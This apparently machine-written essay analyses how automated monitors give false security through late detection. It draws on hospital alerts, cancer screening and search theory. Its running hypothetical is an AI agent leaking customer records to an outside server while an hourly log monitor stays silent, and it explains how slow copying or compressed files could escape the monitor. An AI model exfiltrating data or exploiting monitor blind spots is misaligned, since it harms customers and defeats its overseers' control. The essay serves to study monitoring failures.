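# False security from automated monitors: how late detection of AI misuse and incidents can do harm

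## What is false security, and why does the timing of a missed detection matter?

False security occurs when a detector's silence makes people more confident that nothing is wrong than it should. A detector is an automated system that checks data, messages or actions and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a harmful event. Examples are a bank's fraud filter, a sepsis alert in a hospital, and a program that checks the logs of an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as running code or moving files). Detectors may miss the same event several times before they catch it. These misses make a detector less useful, but they can also do harm if people check less or permit more because no alarm has sounded. An urgent event can then come to light later than it would have with no detector.

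In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database, and a monitor reads the agent's log every hour. At 9:10 the agent starts copying customer records to a server outside the company, and it copies the last one at 11:40. The monitor checks the log at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00 and reports nothing. At 13:00 it raises an alarm that identifies the right agent and describes the leak accurately.

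The harmful event begins at 9:10, which is its onset. Each of the three silent checks is a false negative, a check that reports nothing although the event has begun. (A false positive is an alarm with no harmful event behind it, as when the monitor mistakes a routine backup for a leak.) The detection delay, the time from onset to the first correct alarm, is three hours and fifty minutes. The deadline is the time after onset beyond which a response no longer prevents the main harm. If most of the sensitive records leave in the first two hours, the deadline passes at 11:10, almost two hours before the alarm. This is late detection, a correct alarm that follows one or more false negatives and comes after the point when much of the harm could have been prevented. The leak is also a time-sensitive case, one whose harm grows quickly or becomes irreversible, because nobody can take the records back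 once they have leaked.

Independent discovery means finding the event without the detector, such as when an engineer notices odd network traffic, a customer finds her details for sale, or another company reports the upload. The monitor in this example does review after execution, which means it checks actions that have already taken effect, so even a perfect check at 10:00 could only have limited the loss. Screening before execution would hold each copy command until a check had cleared it.

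### A missed benefit and an added harm

Whether the monitor did any harm that morning depends on what would have happened without it, which the log doesn't record. Suppose nobody at the company looked at outgoing traffic, and the first sign of the leak would have been a customer's complaint three weeks later. The monitor then alerted the company too late to save the data but three weeks sooner than the complaint would have, so the late alert meant a missed benefit, not harm.

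Now suppose an engineer used to look through the traffic at 10:30 each morning, but gave up the habit after the monitor had run for six months without an alarm. She would have seen the transfer forty minutes before the deadline. The monitor's errors are unchanged, yet the company is worse off than it would be with no monitor. The relevant comparison is between the detector's delay and the delay of the discovery it displaced. This is false-security harm, which occurs because a detector's silence or presence weakened independent discovery or encouraged more risk.

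Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022), in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, draw the same distinction with two hospital workflows. Both use the same classifier, a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate. In the automatic workflow, the classifier assigns those patients to intensive care and the rest to regular beds. In the prompting workflow, the admitting physician chooses the bed, and the classifier notifies her only if it predicts deterioration in a patient she has sent to a regular bed. The classifier makes the same predictions and errors in both workflows, so the usual accuracy scores are also the same. But a miss in the automatic workflow puts the patient in the wrong bed, which may be catastrophic, whereas a miss in the prompting workflow leaves him where the physician had already put him. He loses a chance of rescue, but the classifier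 adds no new danger.

That last claim depends on people staying vigilant. Discussing a similar alarm, for cardiac arrest, Handler and colleagues write that a missing alert creates no new harm "so long as normal vigilance is maintained". They also remark that users who never see the negative predictions may assume that a rare event will not occur unless something notifies them, an assumption that would reduce their vigilance. If a physician thinks less hard about beds after a year with the prompt because she expects the classifier to catch the bad cases, her hospital has moved some way towards the automatic workflow, even though the software has not changed.

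How a detector presents negative results also matters. Handler and colleagues imagine a screen that always shows the latest prediction. A clinician sees a correct warning and starts checking a patient's vital signs more often. The next prediction is a false negative, so she assumes the danger has passed and checks less often, which harms the patient. If the system had only sounded alerts, they think it "exceedingly unlikely" that the absence of a second alert would have had this effect. A dashboard that shows a green tick after every hourly check of an AI agent is more like this screen than like an alert-only system.

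### Three routes to added harm

A detector can make matters worse because people pay less attention, organisations remove other checks, or people allow riskier activity when a monitor covers it.

Some patients are diagnosed with cancer after a negative screening test, and their accounts show how an all-clear can reduce attention to warning signs. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had received a bowel cancer diagnosis within two years of a negative test. Most had not suspected cancer when symptoms appeared, and many had not thought of the test. Among those who did think of it, some played down their symptoms, and some said outright that the result had contributed to a delay in seeking help. The interviews gave no strong sign that the result was the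 main or only cause of delay; family holidays and caring for a spouse also contributed. They cannot show how common such delays are, or how long the same people would have waited without a test.

*Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* suggests that the effect has a limit. Participants in its focus groups thought a negative result might delay a visit to the doctor for a while, more often for other people than for themselves, but not if the symptoms persisted. Persistent symptoms are a useful safeguard when a disease gives weeks of repeated signs, but the database leak is over in two and a half hours, which leaves little time for repeated signs to prompt a check.

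The evidence on attention is newer and less direct for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites work in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks that each detect only specific failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents. They tested the code and reviewed its results, but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. They were more confident than the evidence warranted, but the study does not show whether they would have looked harder without tests to rely on.

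Organisations can remove a check even while every employee is still performing it carefully. In the database example, a manager removes the 10:30 traffic review from the rota because the monitor "does that now". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a gradual shift in which a person first approves each action, then watches a stream of actions, and finally receives a summary afterwards. It argues that when a system repairs a software flaw in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck and the organisation will remove it. The paper bases this forecast on incentives and earlier research on automation, and does not measure how many approval steps organisations have removed.

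A monitor can also be silent because its notification channel is broken, as in a case from *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents. A team's database backups had been failing for some time because two pieces of software had incompatible versions. The team didn't know because someone had misconfigured the email system that should have warned them. They found out during another incident, when they needed a backup and no recent one existed. From the outside, a broken channel looks the same as a working one with nothing to report. It left the team worse off than having no notifications at all only if someone would otherwise have tested the backups by hand.

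A monitor can also do harm by encouraging riskier activity, even if everyone stays as watchful as before. Suppose the company gave the agent access to the whole customer database, instead of a small part of it, only because the monitor was in place. The monitor may then find leaks faster than any engineer would and still leave the company worse off, because each leak could expose far more data. There is little direct evidence of this in AI. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 40.2% of the software practitioners it surveyed let agents run with little active monitoring, and that 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip their reading of the agent's displayed reasoning. But the reasons behind the second figure were time, fatigue and too much information, not trust in a detector.

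Other findings are mixed on whether people become less vigilant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which found that greater autonomy gives users natural incentives to oversee less. It also cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which suggest that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. *Integrating Log-Based Security Analytics in Agile Workflows* (2026) followed the introduction of a fraud detector at one organisation and found that the monitoring served as a constant reminder of the risk of account theft, though some staff reported no change in their awareness. A detector can apparently raise vigilance as well as lower it, so experiments on reliance are needed to determine the direction of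 the effect.

### Right about every event and still too late

The database monitor scores 100% on a common measure, event-level recall, because there was one leak and the monitor reported it. Event-level recall is the share of events for which a detector raised at least one correct alarm, however late, unless the measure sets a time limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on monitors for language models, defines missed detection as the probability that the monitor fails to raise an alarm on an unsafe sequence of text. That wording also does not distinguish an alarm at the first step from one at the last.

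*Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a paper on wireless motion sensing, includes timing in its definition of successful detection. An event begins at time *t*₀ and ends at *t*₁, and the time allowed for detection is *D*. Detection succeeds only if the first alarm falls between *t*₀ and the earlier of *t*₀ + *D* and *t*₁. For the leak, *t*₀ is 9:10, *t*₁ is 11:40 and *D* is two hours, so the window closes at 11:10. The alarm came at 13:00, so the leak counts as a miss and recall falls from 100% to zero.

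A slow detector is most likely to be too late for urgent events. Suppose a monitor always needs four hourly checks to recognise trouble, so its delay is between three and four hours. In a year it meets a hundred events, of which ninety-five have deadlines of a week or more and five have deadlines of two hours. It reports all hundred correctly, but it is too late for all five urgent ones. By the time an urgent event occurs, the staff may have seen the monitor succeed dozens of times, always on events where a few hours' delay did no harm, so their trust in it is justified only for events of that kind.

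An alarm must also come early enough before the deadline for someone to respond. Handler and colleagues give the example of an alert for an impending seizure, which is of little use if the drug cannot reach the patient in time. How early the alert must come depends on whether the hospital keeps the drug on the unit or must order it from a central pharmacy. If the company's engineer needs fifteen minutes to read an alarm and cut off the agent's access, an alarm at 11:00 would have led to a response at 11:15, five minutes after the deadline, so only the 10:00 check could have saved most of the data.

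Hospitals have measured such delays. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over 145,885 visits to two US emergency departments in 2023. The median lead time was zero minutes, so the typical alert came no earlier than the onset it was meant to predict. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer version and found median leads of 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the hospitals it studied. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer study measured lead time relative to when clinicians recognised sepsis, as shown by their orders for antibiotics and tests. That baseline is more informative about false security, because a clinician's recognition is a form of independent discovery. The medians cover only the patients whom the model caught.

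### How alarm fatigue differs

Alarm fatigue occurs when people ignore a detector's alarms because too many earlier ones were false. The attack on the retailer Target is a standard example. Target's security systems detected many of the key intrusion attempts, but the volume of alerts overwhelmed the analysts and they missed the early signs, according to a 2014 US Senate analysis recounted in *Combining Exploratory Analysis and Automated Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (Shah, Abualhaol and colleagues, 2026). *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents with advanced AI models, warns of the same problem in AI monitoring, where too many false positives lead operators to assume an alert is probably another false alarm.

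Investigators can often use the incident record to distinguish false security from alarm fatigue. If a correct alarm sounded before the deadline and nobody acted, the response failed, possibly because of alarm fatigue. If no alarm sounded in time, and people had relaxed or dropped their own checks because the monitor was quiet, the problem was false security.

The distinction matters in practice because reducing alarm fatigue can increase false security. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested detectors that watch for changes in the data reaching a machine-learning model. A standard statistical correction for repeated testing substantially cut false alarms in all three detectors the study applied it to, but lowered sensitivity to real changes. An operator who uses this correction gets longer periods without an alarm, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

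## When does a detector leave a case worse off than no detector?

Nobody can observe the same leak both with and without a monitor. To tell when a detector does harm, we have to compare many similar events with and without one, and see what share of each group comes to light before the deadline. A small model with invented numbers illustrates which events are at risk.

### A model of lost vigilance

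Suppose that without a detector, people find an ongoing event at a constant rate of *a* per hour. If *a* is 0.5, they have about a 5% chance of finding it in any six minutes and take two hours on average to find it. The chance that the event is still hidden after *D* hours is exp(−*aD*), where exp(*x*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost objects, uses the same curve. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) calls the exponential function one of the most frequently used descriptions of how the chance of detection grows with effort.

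Now add a detector that catches a share *p* of events at onset and catches the rest only at a later time *L*. While it is silent, people find events at a lower rate, *b*. For a deadline *D* earlier than *L*, an event goes undiscovered too long only if the detector misses it at onset and people then fail to find it within *D* hours. The share missed is therefore (1 − *p*) exp(−*bD*), against exp(−*aD*) with no detector. The detector does harm when its share is the larger of the two, which after taking logarithms means

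(*a* − *b*)*D* > ln(1/(1 − *p*)).

The left side measures the vigilance that people lose, calculated as the drop in their rate of discovery multiplied by the hours before the deadline. The right side is how much lost vigilance the detector can offset by catching events at onset. It is 0.69 for a detector that catches half of events at onset and 2.3 for one that catches 90%.

If the detector's silence doesn't make people less watchful, *b* equals *a*, the left side is zero, and the detector can't do harm however many events it misses. Handler and colleagues assume this "normal vigilance" for their cardiac arrest alarm. If people stop looking altogether, *b* is zero, and the detector does harm whenever people alone would have found more than a share *p* of events in time.

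For a worked example, let *a* be 0.5, *b* 0.1, *p* 0.6 and *L* twelve hours.

| Deadline | Events that come to light in time, no detector | Events that come to light in time, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22.1% | 62.0% |
| 3 hours | 77.7% | 70.4% |
| 6 hours | 95.0% | 78.0% |
| 11 hours | 99.6% | 86.7% |
| 12 hours | 99.8% | 100% |

The allowance is ln(2.5), or 0.916, and people lose 0.4 of vigilance per hour, so harm begins at a deadline of about 2.3 hours. It ends at a deadline of twelve hours, when the late alarm arrives in time. The detector helps most with the most urgent events, because people alone would hardly ever find those quickly enough. It does harm when an attentive person would have enough time to notice the event but the late alarm would miss the deadline. The loss is largest, at 17 percentage points, for a deadline of a little over six hours.

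A company that tracked only the median time to discovery would miss this pattern and see a large improvement. The median falls from 83 minutes to zero because the detector catches more than half of all events at onset. But the mean rises from 2 hours to about 2.8 because long waits in a minority of cases add more time than the instant catches save.

In the same model, with a three-hour deadline and a detector that catches 60% of events at onset, people's own discovery rate can fall from 0.5 to about 0.195 per hour as they relax before the detector does harm. If the rate falls to 0.1, the detector would have to catch about 70% of events at onset to make up for it.

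Whether the detector does more harm than good depends on the mix of events. It raises the share caught in time by about 40 percentage points for events with a half-hour deadline and lowers it by 17 for events with a six-hour deadline. If a company faced only these two kinds, the detector would be harmful overall once six-hour events outnumbered half-hour events by about 2.3 to one. Even when the detector helps overall, some events that people would have caught in time are now discovered too late.

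### When people also take more risk

Economists who model epidemics have studied the same problem, in which a protective measure makes people less cautious. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2020) separates the direct effect of a health measure, with behaviour held fixed, from the effect of people changing their behaviour in response. When infection is common and harmful, people are already keeping their distance, and a partly effective treatment can lead them to relax so much that the total harm to health from infections increases.

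The detector's effect can be split the same way. With no detector, 22.3% of events go undiscovered past a three-hour deadline. The detector would cut that to 8.9% if people kept looking as hard as before. But they search less once they have it, which raises the share to 29.6%, higher than with no detector.

*Testing, Voluntary Social Distancing and the Spread of an Infection* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2020) uses a model to show how infection tests can increase infections. Tests allow infected people to be isolated, so more testing always reduces infections if social activity stays fixed. But people who expect tests to remove the infected from circulation feel safer and meet more. At lower levels of testing, this can make infections rise as testing increases. At high levels, everyone is already as active as before the epidemic, so more testing only helps. A government with few tests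 may therefore do best to leave some unused, unless it can require people to keep their distance, in which case it should use them all. Similarly, a rule that keeps the engineer's 10:30 traffic review in place would prevent the harm without giving up the monitor.

The small model can also include extra risk. Suppose the company gives its agent more freedom because it has a monitor, and this multiplies the number of leaks by *k*. If people stay as watchful as before, the monitor does harm once *k*(1 − *p*) exceeds 1. For *p* = 0.6, that means more than two and a half times as many leaks. With a three-hour deadline, neither a drop in *b* to 0.3 nor a 40% rise in leaks makes the monitor harmful by itself, but together they leave the company slightly worse off than with no monitor.

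The number of events can also rise because someone takes advantage of the lack of an alarm. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models a company and its dishonest users as players in a game. Dishonest users decide whether to break in, and the company can pay to inspect a user's activity by hand. An intrusion detector flags users who look suspicious. In most of the cases considered, the detector lowers the company's total loss or leaves it unchanged, but in some it increases both hacking and the loss.

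Suppose, in their model, that an inspection pays for itself only if the user has at least a 2% chance of being an intruder. With no detector, intrusions settle at 2% of users, because the company would inspect everyone above that level and nobody below it. Then add a detector that flags 60% of intruders and 10% of honest users. An unflagged user is now less likely to be an intruder, so the company won't inspect unflagged users until intrusions reach about 4.4% of all users. If intruders gain enough to accept a 60% risk of inspection, intrusions can therefore more than double.

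This result holds only if intruders anticipate how the company will react, so it doesn't apply to a leak that an agent causes by mistake. The detector must also be badly chosen. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that a detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. The paper also finds that a detector's value is never negative if the company configures it optimally for the hackers it faces.

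All of these are theoretical results. They show that harm is possible under stated assumptions, and they don't measure how much people relax.

### How much reassurance does silence justify?

It is reasonable to relax somewhat after a silent check, because silence from a detector that sometimes works is evidence that nothing is wrong. *A Quickest Detection Problem with False Negatives* (De Angelis, Garg and Zhou, 2022) gives a formula for how much the probability of an event falls. If the probability before the check is π and the detector misses a share ε of events, the probability after a silent check is επ/(1 − (1 − ε)π), assuming no false alarms. With a 1% starting probability and a 40% miss rate, one silent check lowers the probability to about 0.4%.

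An alarm's silence should also change how people weigh their own evidence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) analyses a person who makes a judgement with help from an alarm. This person should act on weaker evidence than usual when the alarm sounds and demand stronger evidence than usual when it is silent. The right distance between these two standards depends only on the alarm's accuracy, not on the person's skill or the consequences of mistakes. In the paper's example, a moderately accurate alarm justifies asking for evidence about 2.7 times as strong when it is silent.

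They also show that a weak alarm can improve a person's detection only slightly but can worsen it by more. They score detection ability as the gap, in standard deviations, between readings with an event and readings without one. A person who scores 1 can reach about 1.3 by making the best use of an equally good alarm, but only about 1.08 with an alarm that scores 0.5. If she trusts the weaker alarm too much, she can do worse than she would alone.

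The small model can show how far the engineer can reasonably relax. Suppose each extra bit of looking takes her the same amount of time. It is worth that time only while the chance that a leak is present and still hidden is large enough. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* describes an optimal search in the same way: the searcher adds effort at each place until the return on further effort falls to a threshold. A silent check lowers the chance of a hidden leak before the engineer starts looking, so she reaches her stopping point with less work.

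For a rare event, the stopping point leaves almost exactly the same chance of an undiscovered leak as having no detector, so the detector saves her time without making the company less safe. With a three-hour deadline, she reaches that point when she slows from 0.5 to about 0.195 discoveries per hour, the break-even rate from the worked example. Slowing further, to 0.1, leaves the company less safe than it would be with no detector.

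This match depends on the engineer knowing the detector's miss rate and the deadline, and weighing the damage properly. A pace that suits events with a week to spare may be far too slow for urgent ones.

### Independent misses and persistent blind spots

A detector most easily gives false reassurance when it checks repeatedly. Suppose again that the chance of a leak is 1%, and that the detector never gives a false alarm and has 60% sensitivity, meaning it catches 60% of the leaks it checks. It checks ten times and raises no alarm. If each miss is independent of the others, a leak would go undetected through all ten checks with probability 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000, and the remaining chance of a leak is about one in a million.

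But the detector may always miss the same 40% of leaks, perhaps because the agent compresses the records and the monitor can't read compressed files. The first silent check then rules out the leaks that the monitor can recognise, and the other nine add no information. The remaining chance of a leak is about 1 in 250, almost four thousand times as high as it would be if each check had an independent chance of catching the leak.

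A monitor may miss the same kinds of error every time, but engineers often reason as if misses were independent. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems (Technical Report)* (2020) argues that a 90% false negative rate can be acceptable for rare software errors, because a monitor that catches one in ten would take roughly ten times as long on average to find an error. That holds if each occurrence of the error has its own one-in-ten chance of detection. If the monitor instead cannot detect nine out of ten kinds of error, it will catch the remaining kind the first time it occurs but never find the other nine.

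Ordinary scores may not distinguish the two situations. Handler and colleagues compare two imaginary classifiers that each make ten predictions per event. One gets five right and five wrong for every event, so it catches them all. The other gets all ten right for half of the events and all ten wrong for the rest, so it misses half of them. Their counts of correct and incorrect predictions are nearly identical.

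The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how a persistent blind spot can mislead careful people. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) recount in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that ships listened for 31 days for the underwater beacons on the plane's flight recorders and heard nothing. A sonar search that August covered an area where the ships had not listened and found no wreck, nor did a larger search in 2010. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, near the centre of the original search circle, after searching there for one week.

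The beacons on Air France Flight 447 had failed. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the maps suggest that the ships had listened over the crash site itself. After hearing nothing, the searchers kept searching, but elsewhere. A dead beacon is silent on every pass, so a month of listening near it gives no more information than a single pass. Stone and colleagues lower the probability of each location according to the chance that a search would have found the wreck there. This is the right rule, but its result depends on that chance, which is much lower than repeated passes would suggest when the beacon may be dead.

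The same mistake can make an otherwise reasonable drop in vigilance harmful. Suppose the database monitor reads the log twice at onset and raises no alert either time, and the engineer treats the two results as independent. If they were independent, she would be justified in not looking at all. But if the monitor missed the same leak twice for the same reason, the company catches 60% of leaks within three hours, compared with 77.7% with no monitor.

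So far, any leak was already there before the first check. In practice a leak can begin at any time, and in the model of De Angelis and colleagues the probability of an event drifts upwards again over time. In one simulation, the inspector tests whenever the probability reaches about 79%. A negative result lowers it only to about 60%, and she keeps watching.

Suppose a leak has a 1% chance of starting in each hour and nobody else is looking. If the monitor checks hourly and its misses are independent, the chance of a hidden leak levels off at about 1 in 150, rather than falling to one in a million. If the monitor has a persistent blind spot, the chance keeps rising, because each hour brings another chance of a leak that the monitor can't recognise until someone fixes the blind spot. The chance of a hidden leak is then about 1 in 25 after ten hours without an alert, so a long silence should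 make people more worried.

### What changes if the assumptions fail?

People rarely check at a constant rate. The engineer in the database example looked once a day, and some events become more obvious as they go on. The harm condition still applies if *a* and *b* change over time. The vigilance lost is then the gap between the two rates, added up over the hours before the deadline. If the detector's silence lowers the rate for only the first two hours, the total loss in the worked example is 0.8. This is less than the allowance of 0.916, so the detector does no harm at any deadline.

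Which events the detector catches matters more. In the model, all events are equally easy for people to find, but a detector may catch mainly the obvious ones. In the extreme case, people would have found all of those before the deadline anyway, so the detector adds no timely detections and does harm if people become any less vigilant. Meyer and Kuchar likewise warn that a person and an alarm often rely on related information, which reduces what the alarm can add.

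The events a detector misses may also be less urgent than those it catches. *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* studied a blood test that can point to ovarian cancer. Women with cancer who had a normal result waited longer for a diagnosis than those with an abnormal result, yet most of them still had early-stage disease when diagnosed. An early cancer may be harder to detect and slower to do damage. A longer delay after a false negative therefore doesn't prove that the false negative made the outcome worse.

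A sharp deadline is another simplification. De Angelis and colleagues instead assume that the loss grows in proportion to the delay. Only the mean delay then matters, and the detector in the worked example is harmful overall because it raises the mean from 2 hours to 2.8.

Most real losses lie somewhere between these extremes. If an agent copies records at a steady pace and has them all after two and a half hours, the company loses on average 57% of them without a detector and 35% with one. The detector is worth having here, although its accuracy and the engineers' relaxation are unchanged. If the copying took more than about six and a half hours, the detector would do harm. Whether a given amount of relaxation is dangerous therefore depends on how the damage grows hour by hour.

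The model leaves out false alarms, which weaken the case for the detector by taking time from people who might otherwise discover events themselves. If false alarms halve the engineers' rate of discovery in the worked example, from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of events found within three hours falls from 70.4% to 65.6%. False alarms can be frequent. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, one detector with small daily batches of data raised an alarm on nearly all of 30 days in which nothing had changed.

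False alarms also make silence less informative, because they make a detector silent less often when nothing is wrong. The alarm in Meyer and Kuchar's example catches about 79% of events but also sounds in about 42% of cases with no event. With no false alarms, its silence would have justified demanding evidence 4.7 times as strong, rather than 2.7 times. A higher *p* usually comes with more false alarms. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, for example, a threshold that makes the monitor flag unsafe text sooner also makes it more likely to flag safe text.

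## Why does a correct alarm come late?

A system can take hours to stop a leak even if its monitor can detect one in seconds. Suppose the company buys a better database monitor that would detect the leak on its first check. The monitor still checks the log once an hour and raises an alarm only after two positive checks in a row. The alarm goes to a reviewer, who decides whether to pass it on to an engineer. The leak again starts at 9:10, and the deadline is 11:10.

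| Stage | Time it takes | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next hourly check | 50 minutes | 10:00 |
| Classifier reads the log | 2 seconds | 10:00 |
| Wait for a second positive check | 60 minutes | 11:00 |
| Alarm waits for a reviewer | 25 minutes | 11:25 |
| Reviewer decides that the leak is real | 10 minutes | 11:35 |
| Message reaches an engineer who can revoke access | 10 minutes | 11:45 |
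| Engineer reads the alarm and cuts off the agent | 15 minutes | 12:00 |

The alarm sounds at 11:00, ten minutes before the deadline, but the engineer doesn't respond until 12:00, when all the records are gone. The classifier accounts for only two seconds of the delay of two hours and fifty minutes, so a faster one would help the company almost not at all. If the monitor checked the log every five minutes and nothing else changed, the second positive check would come at 9:20 and the engineer would cut off the agent at 10:20.

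This budget is optimistic because it assumes that the first check after the leak starts contains enough evidence to recognise it, and that no earlier alarm has muted the monitor.

### How much evidence does an alarm need?

Quickest detection is the statistical theory of spotting a change soon after it begins. An observer watches a noisy signal whose behaviour shifts at an unknown moment. If she raises the alarm on weak evidence, she will raise many false ones, and if she waits for strong evidence, she will be late. De Angelis and colleagues, whose paper on imperfect inspections supplied the formula for a silent check, trace the problem to radar and to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev's work in the 1960s. They write the classical total penalty as a penalty for a false alarm plus a penalty for each unit of delay.

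A common method keeps a running score. Each new observation raises the score if it is more likely during an event than in normal conditions, and lowers it if it is less likely. The change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, in units called nats. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold *h*.

In normal conditions the score tends to fall back to zero, and a threshold of *h* keeps false alarms at least exp(*h*) observations apart on average. Once the event begins, the score climbs by an average of *I* nats per observation, where *I* is the information that each observation gives about the change. An operator who wants an average of *T* observations between false alarms can therefore set *h* to ln *T*, and the score needs roughly this long to reach it:

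delay ≈ ln(*T*) / *I*.

An observation gives 0.5 nats if, for example, the event shifts a normally distributed reading by one standard deviation. The delay is then about 14 observations with 1,000 observations between false alarms, and about 28 with 1,000,000. Doubling the delay therefore cuts false alarms to a thousandth, which is worthwhile if 28 observations fit comfortably before the deadline. They take 28 minutes at one reading a minute and more than a day at one an hour.

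Subtle events take much longer to detect. If the shift is half a standard deviation, each observation gives only 0.125 nats of evidence, and the two delays grow to about 55 and 111 observations. An agent that copies records slowly enough to look almost normal would therefore have a long time to act before the alarm.

The approximation works best when false alarms are rare, the observer knows what kind of change to look for, and each observation adds new information. Reading the same log twice as often doesn't halve the delay if each reading mostly repeats the one before.

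### The trade-off in a stroke monitor

Stroke treatments work best soon after onset, so a few minutes' delay matters. Messé, Kasner and colleagues, in *Derivation and Validation of an Algorithm to Detect Stroke Using Arm Accelerometry* (2023), put motion sensors on both wrists of hospital patients and looked for unequal arm movement. They tested the algorithm on 33 patients with an acute stroke and weakness in one arm, and on 167 surgical patients without a stroke. Every 15 minutes, it checked several stretches of recent movement, the longest covering 90 minutes, and sounded an alarm if any of them looked like a stroke. Using a shorter stretch allows a quicker but less accurate answer.

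Moving from a sensitive setting to a stricter one cut the median number of false alarms from 3.6 to 1.1 per patient per day, but it raised the median time to detection from 15 to 29 minutes. The share of strokes that the algorithm would detect within an hour fell from 91% to 76%.

The stricter setting lengthened the delay more than the formula would predict. If each 15-minute run counts as one observation, cutting false alarms from 3.6 to 1.1 per day should lengthen the delay by about a third, but the median delay nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to average delays and much rarer false alarms. Part of the gap may arise because successive runs share much of their data, so each new run adds less information than an independent one would.

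This study timed detection from the start of monitoring, in patients who had already had a stroke. The systematic review *AI-integrated smartwatch monitoring for early detection of stroke and hemorrhage* (Khan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 15 and 29 minutes as times after stroke onset, which the study did not measure. Messé and colleagues expect detection to be faster in practice, because an alarm may sound while a stretch of data still includes movement from before the stroke. But that normal movement could also make the signs of the stroke harder to detect, so answering the question requires a trial that follows patients from before onset.

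Other reasons for caution are that most of the strokes were moderate or severe and that two of the researchers hold equity in a company that has licensed the algorithm. Khan and colleagues also judge the risk of bias in this small field to be moderate to high. They describe a trial of another wristband system in 30 patients, in which almost everyone received false alarms and nobody had a stroke.

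Even 29 minutes may be a large improvement. Messé and colleagues cite studies of strokes in hospital in which roughly two to ten hours passed between when a patient last seemed well and when someone noticed symptoms. The stroke may have begun at any point in that gap, so the true delay was probably shorter. The figures also come from wards without the wristband. Nurses who rely on one might check on patients less often, and the harm condition would then apply.

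### When the inspection can miss too

In the classical problem, the observer learns for certain whether the change has happened once she raises the alarm. De Angelis and colleagues instead give her an inspection that can miss a change that has happened. She watches a noisy signal for free and pays a fixed price for each inspection, as a doctor might follow a patient's temperature and order an expensive scan only when worried enough. The best policy is to inspect each time the probability that the change has happened reaches a threshold.

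The simulation uses a 40% miss rate and a threshold of about 79%, so an inspection finds the change with probability 0.6 × 0.79, or about 48%, and the observer needs 2.1 inspections on average. Some inspections come back negative because nothing has changed yet, and others because they miss the change.

A less accurate inspection causes delay in two ways. The observer does better to wait for more evidence before inspecting, so the first inspection comes later, and it may then take several attempts to find the change. However, the observer repeats a poor inspection sooner, because a negative result barely lowers the probability that the change has happened. As the miss rate approaches 100%, so does the probability at which the observer inspects. De Angelis and colleagues note that this could be undesirable in practice, because at some point the danger is probable enough that someone should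 act regardless of what an inspection can show.

Their model treats each miss as independent, so repeating an inspection sooner doesn't help against a persistent blind spot.

### The price of asking twice

Many systems require repeated confirmation before they sound an alarm. Suppose the database monitor checks hourly, detects an ongoing leak in 60% of checks, and wrongly reports a leak in 1% of checks when there is none, with all errors independent. If one positive check triggers the alarm, the average detection delay is 1 hour 10 minutes and a false alarm sounds about every four days. If the alarm requires two positive checks in a row, false alarms are about 14 months apart, but the average delay rises to almost four hours.

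The effect on urgent leaks is worse than the averages show. The monitor runs only two hourly checks in the first two hours of a leak. In that time, it reports 84% of leaks under the first rule, which requires only one positive check, and 36% under the second, which requires two.

The company could instead run the second check one minute after the first positive result, which would reduce the average delay to about 2 hours 20 minutes. But the log would be almost the same a minute later, so the second check may well repeat the first check's mistake. The rule would then remove fewer false alarms than it would if the two checks' errors were independent.

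Smoothing a score over time also delays the alarm. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a ward monitor that scores a patient's risk every hour and calls for help at 0.6. One version uses only the latest reading, while another adds 30% of the latest reading to 70% of the previous score. If a stable patient suddenly develops low blood pressure, low oxygen, fast breathing and an abnormal mental state, the paper's formula gives a reading of 0.76. The first version calls for help at once. The second version's hourly scores are 0.23, 0.39, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.63, so it calls four hours later.

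In their own simulated cases, the versions raised alarms at similar times. Their main reason for smoothing is that it lets staff watch concern build up, and they treat a score above 0.3 as an early sign. A nurse who could see the score would have that sign three hours before the smoothed version raised an alarm. If the system showed only alarms, she would see nothing until the fifth reading.

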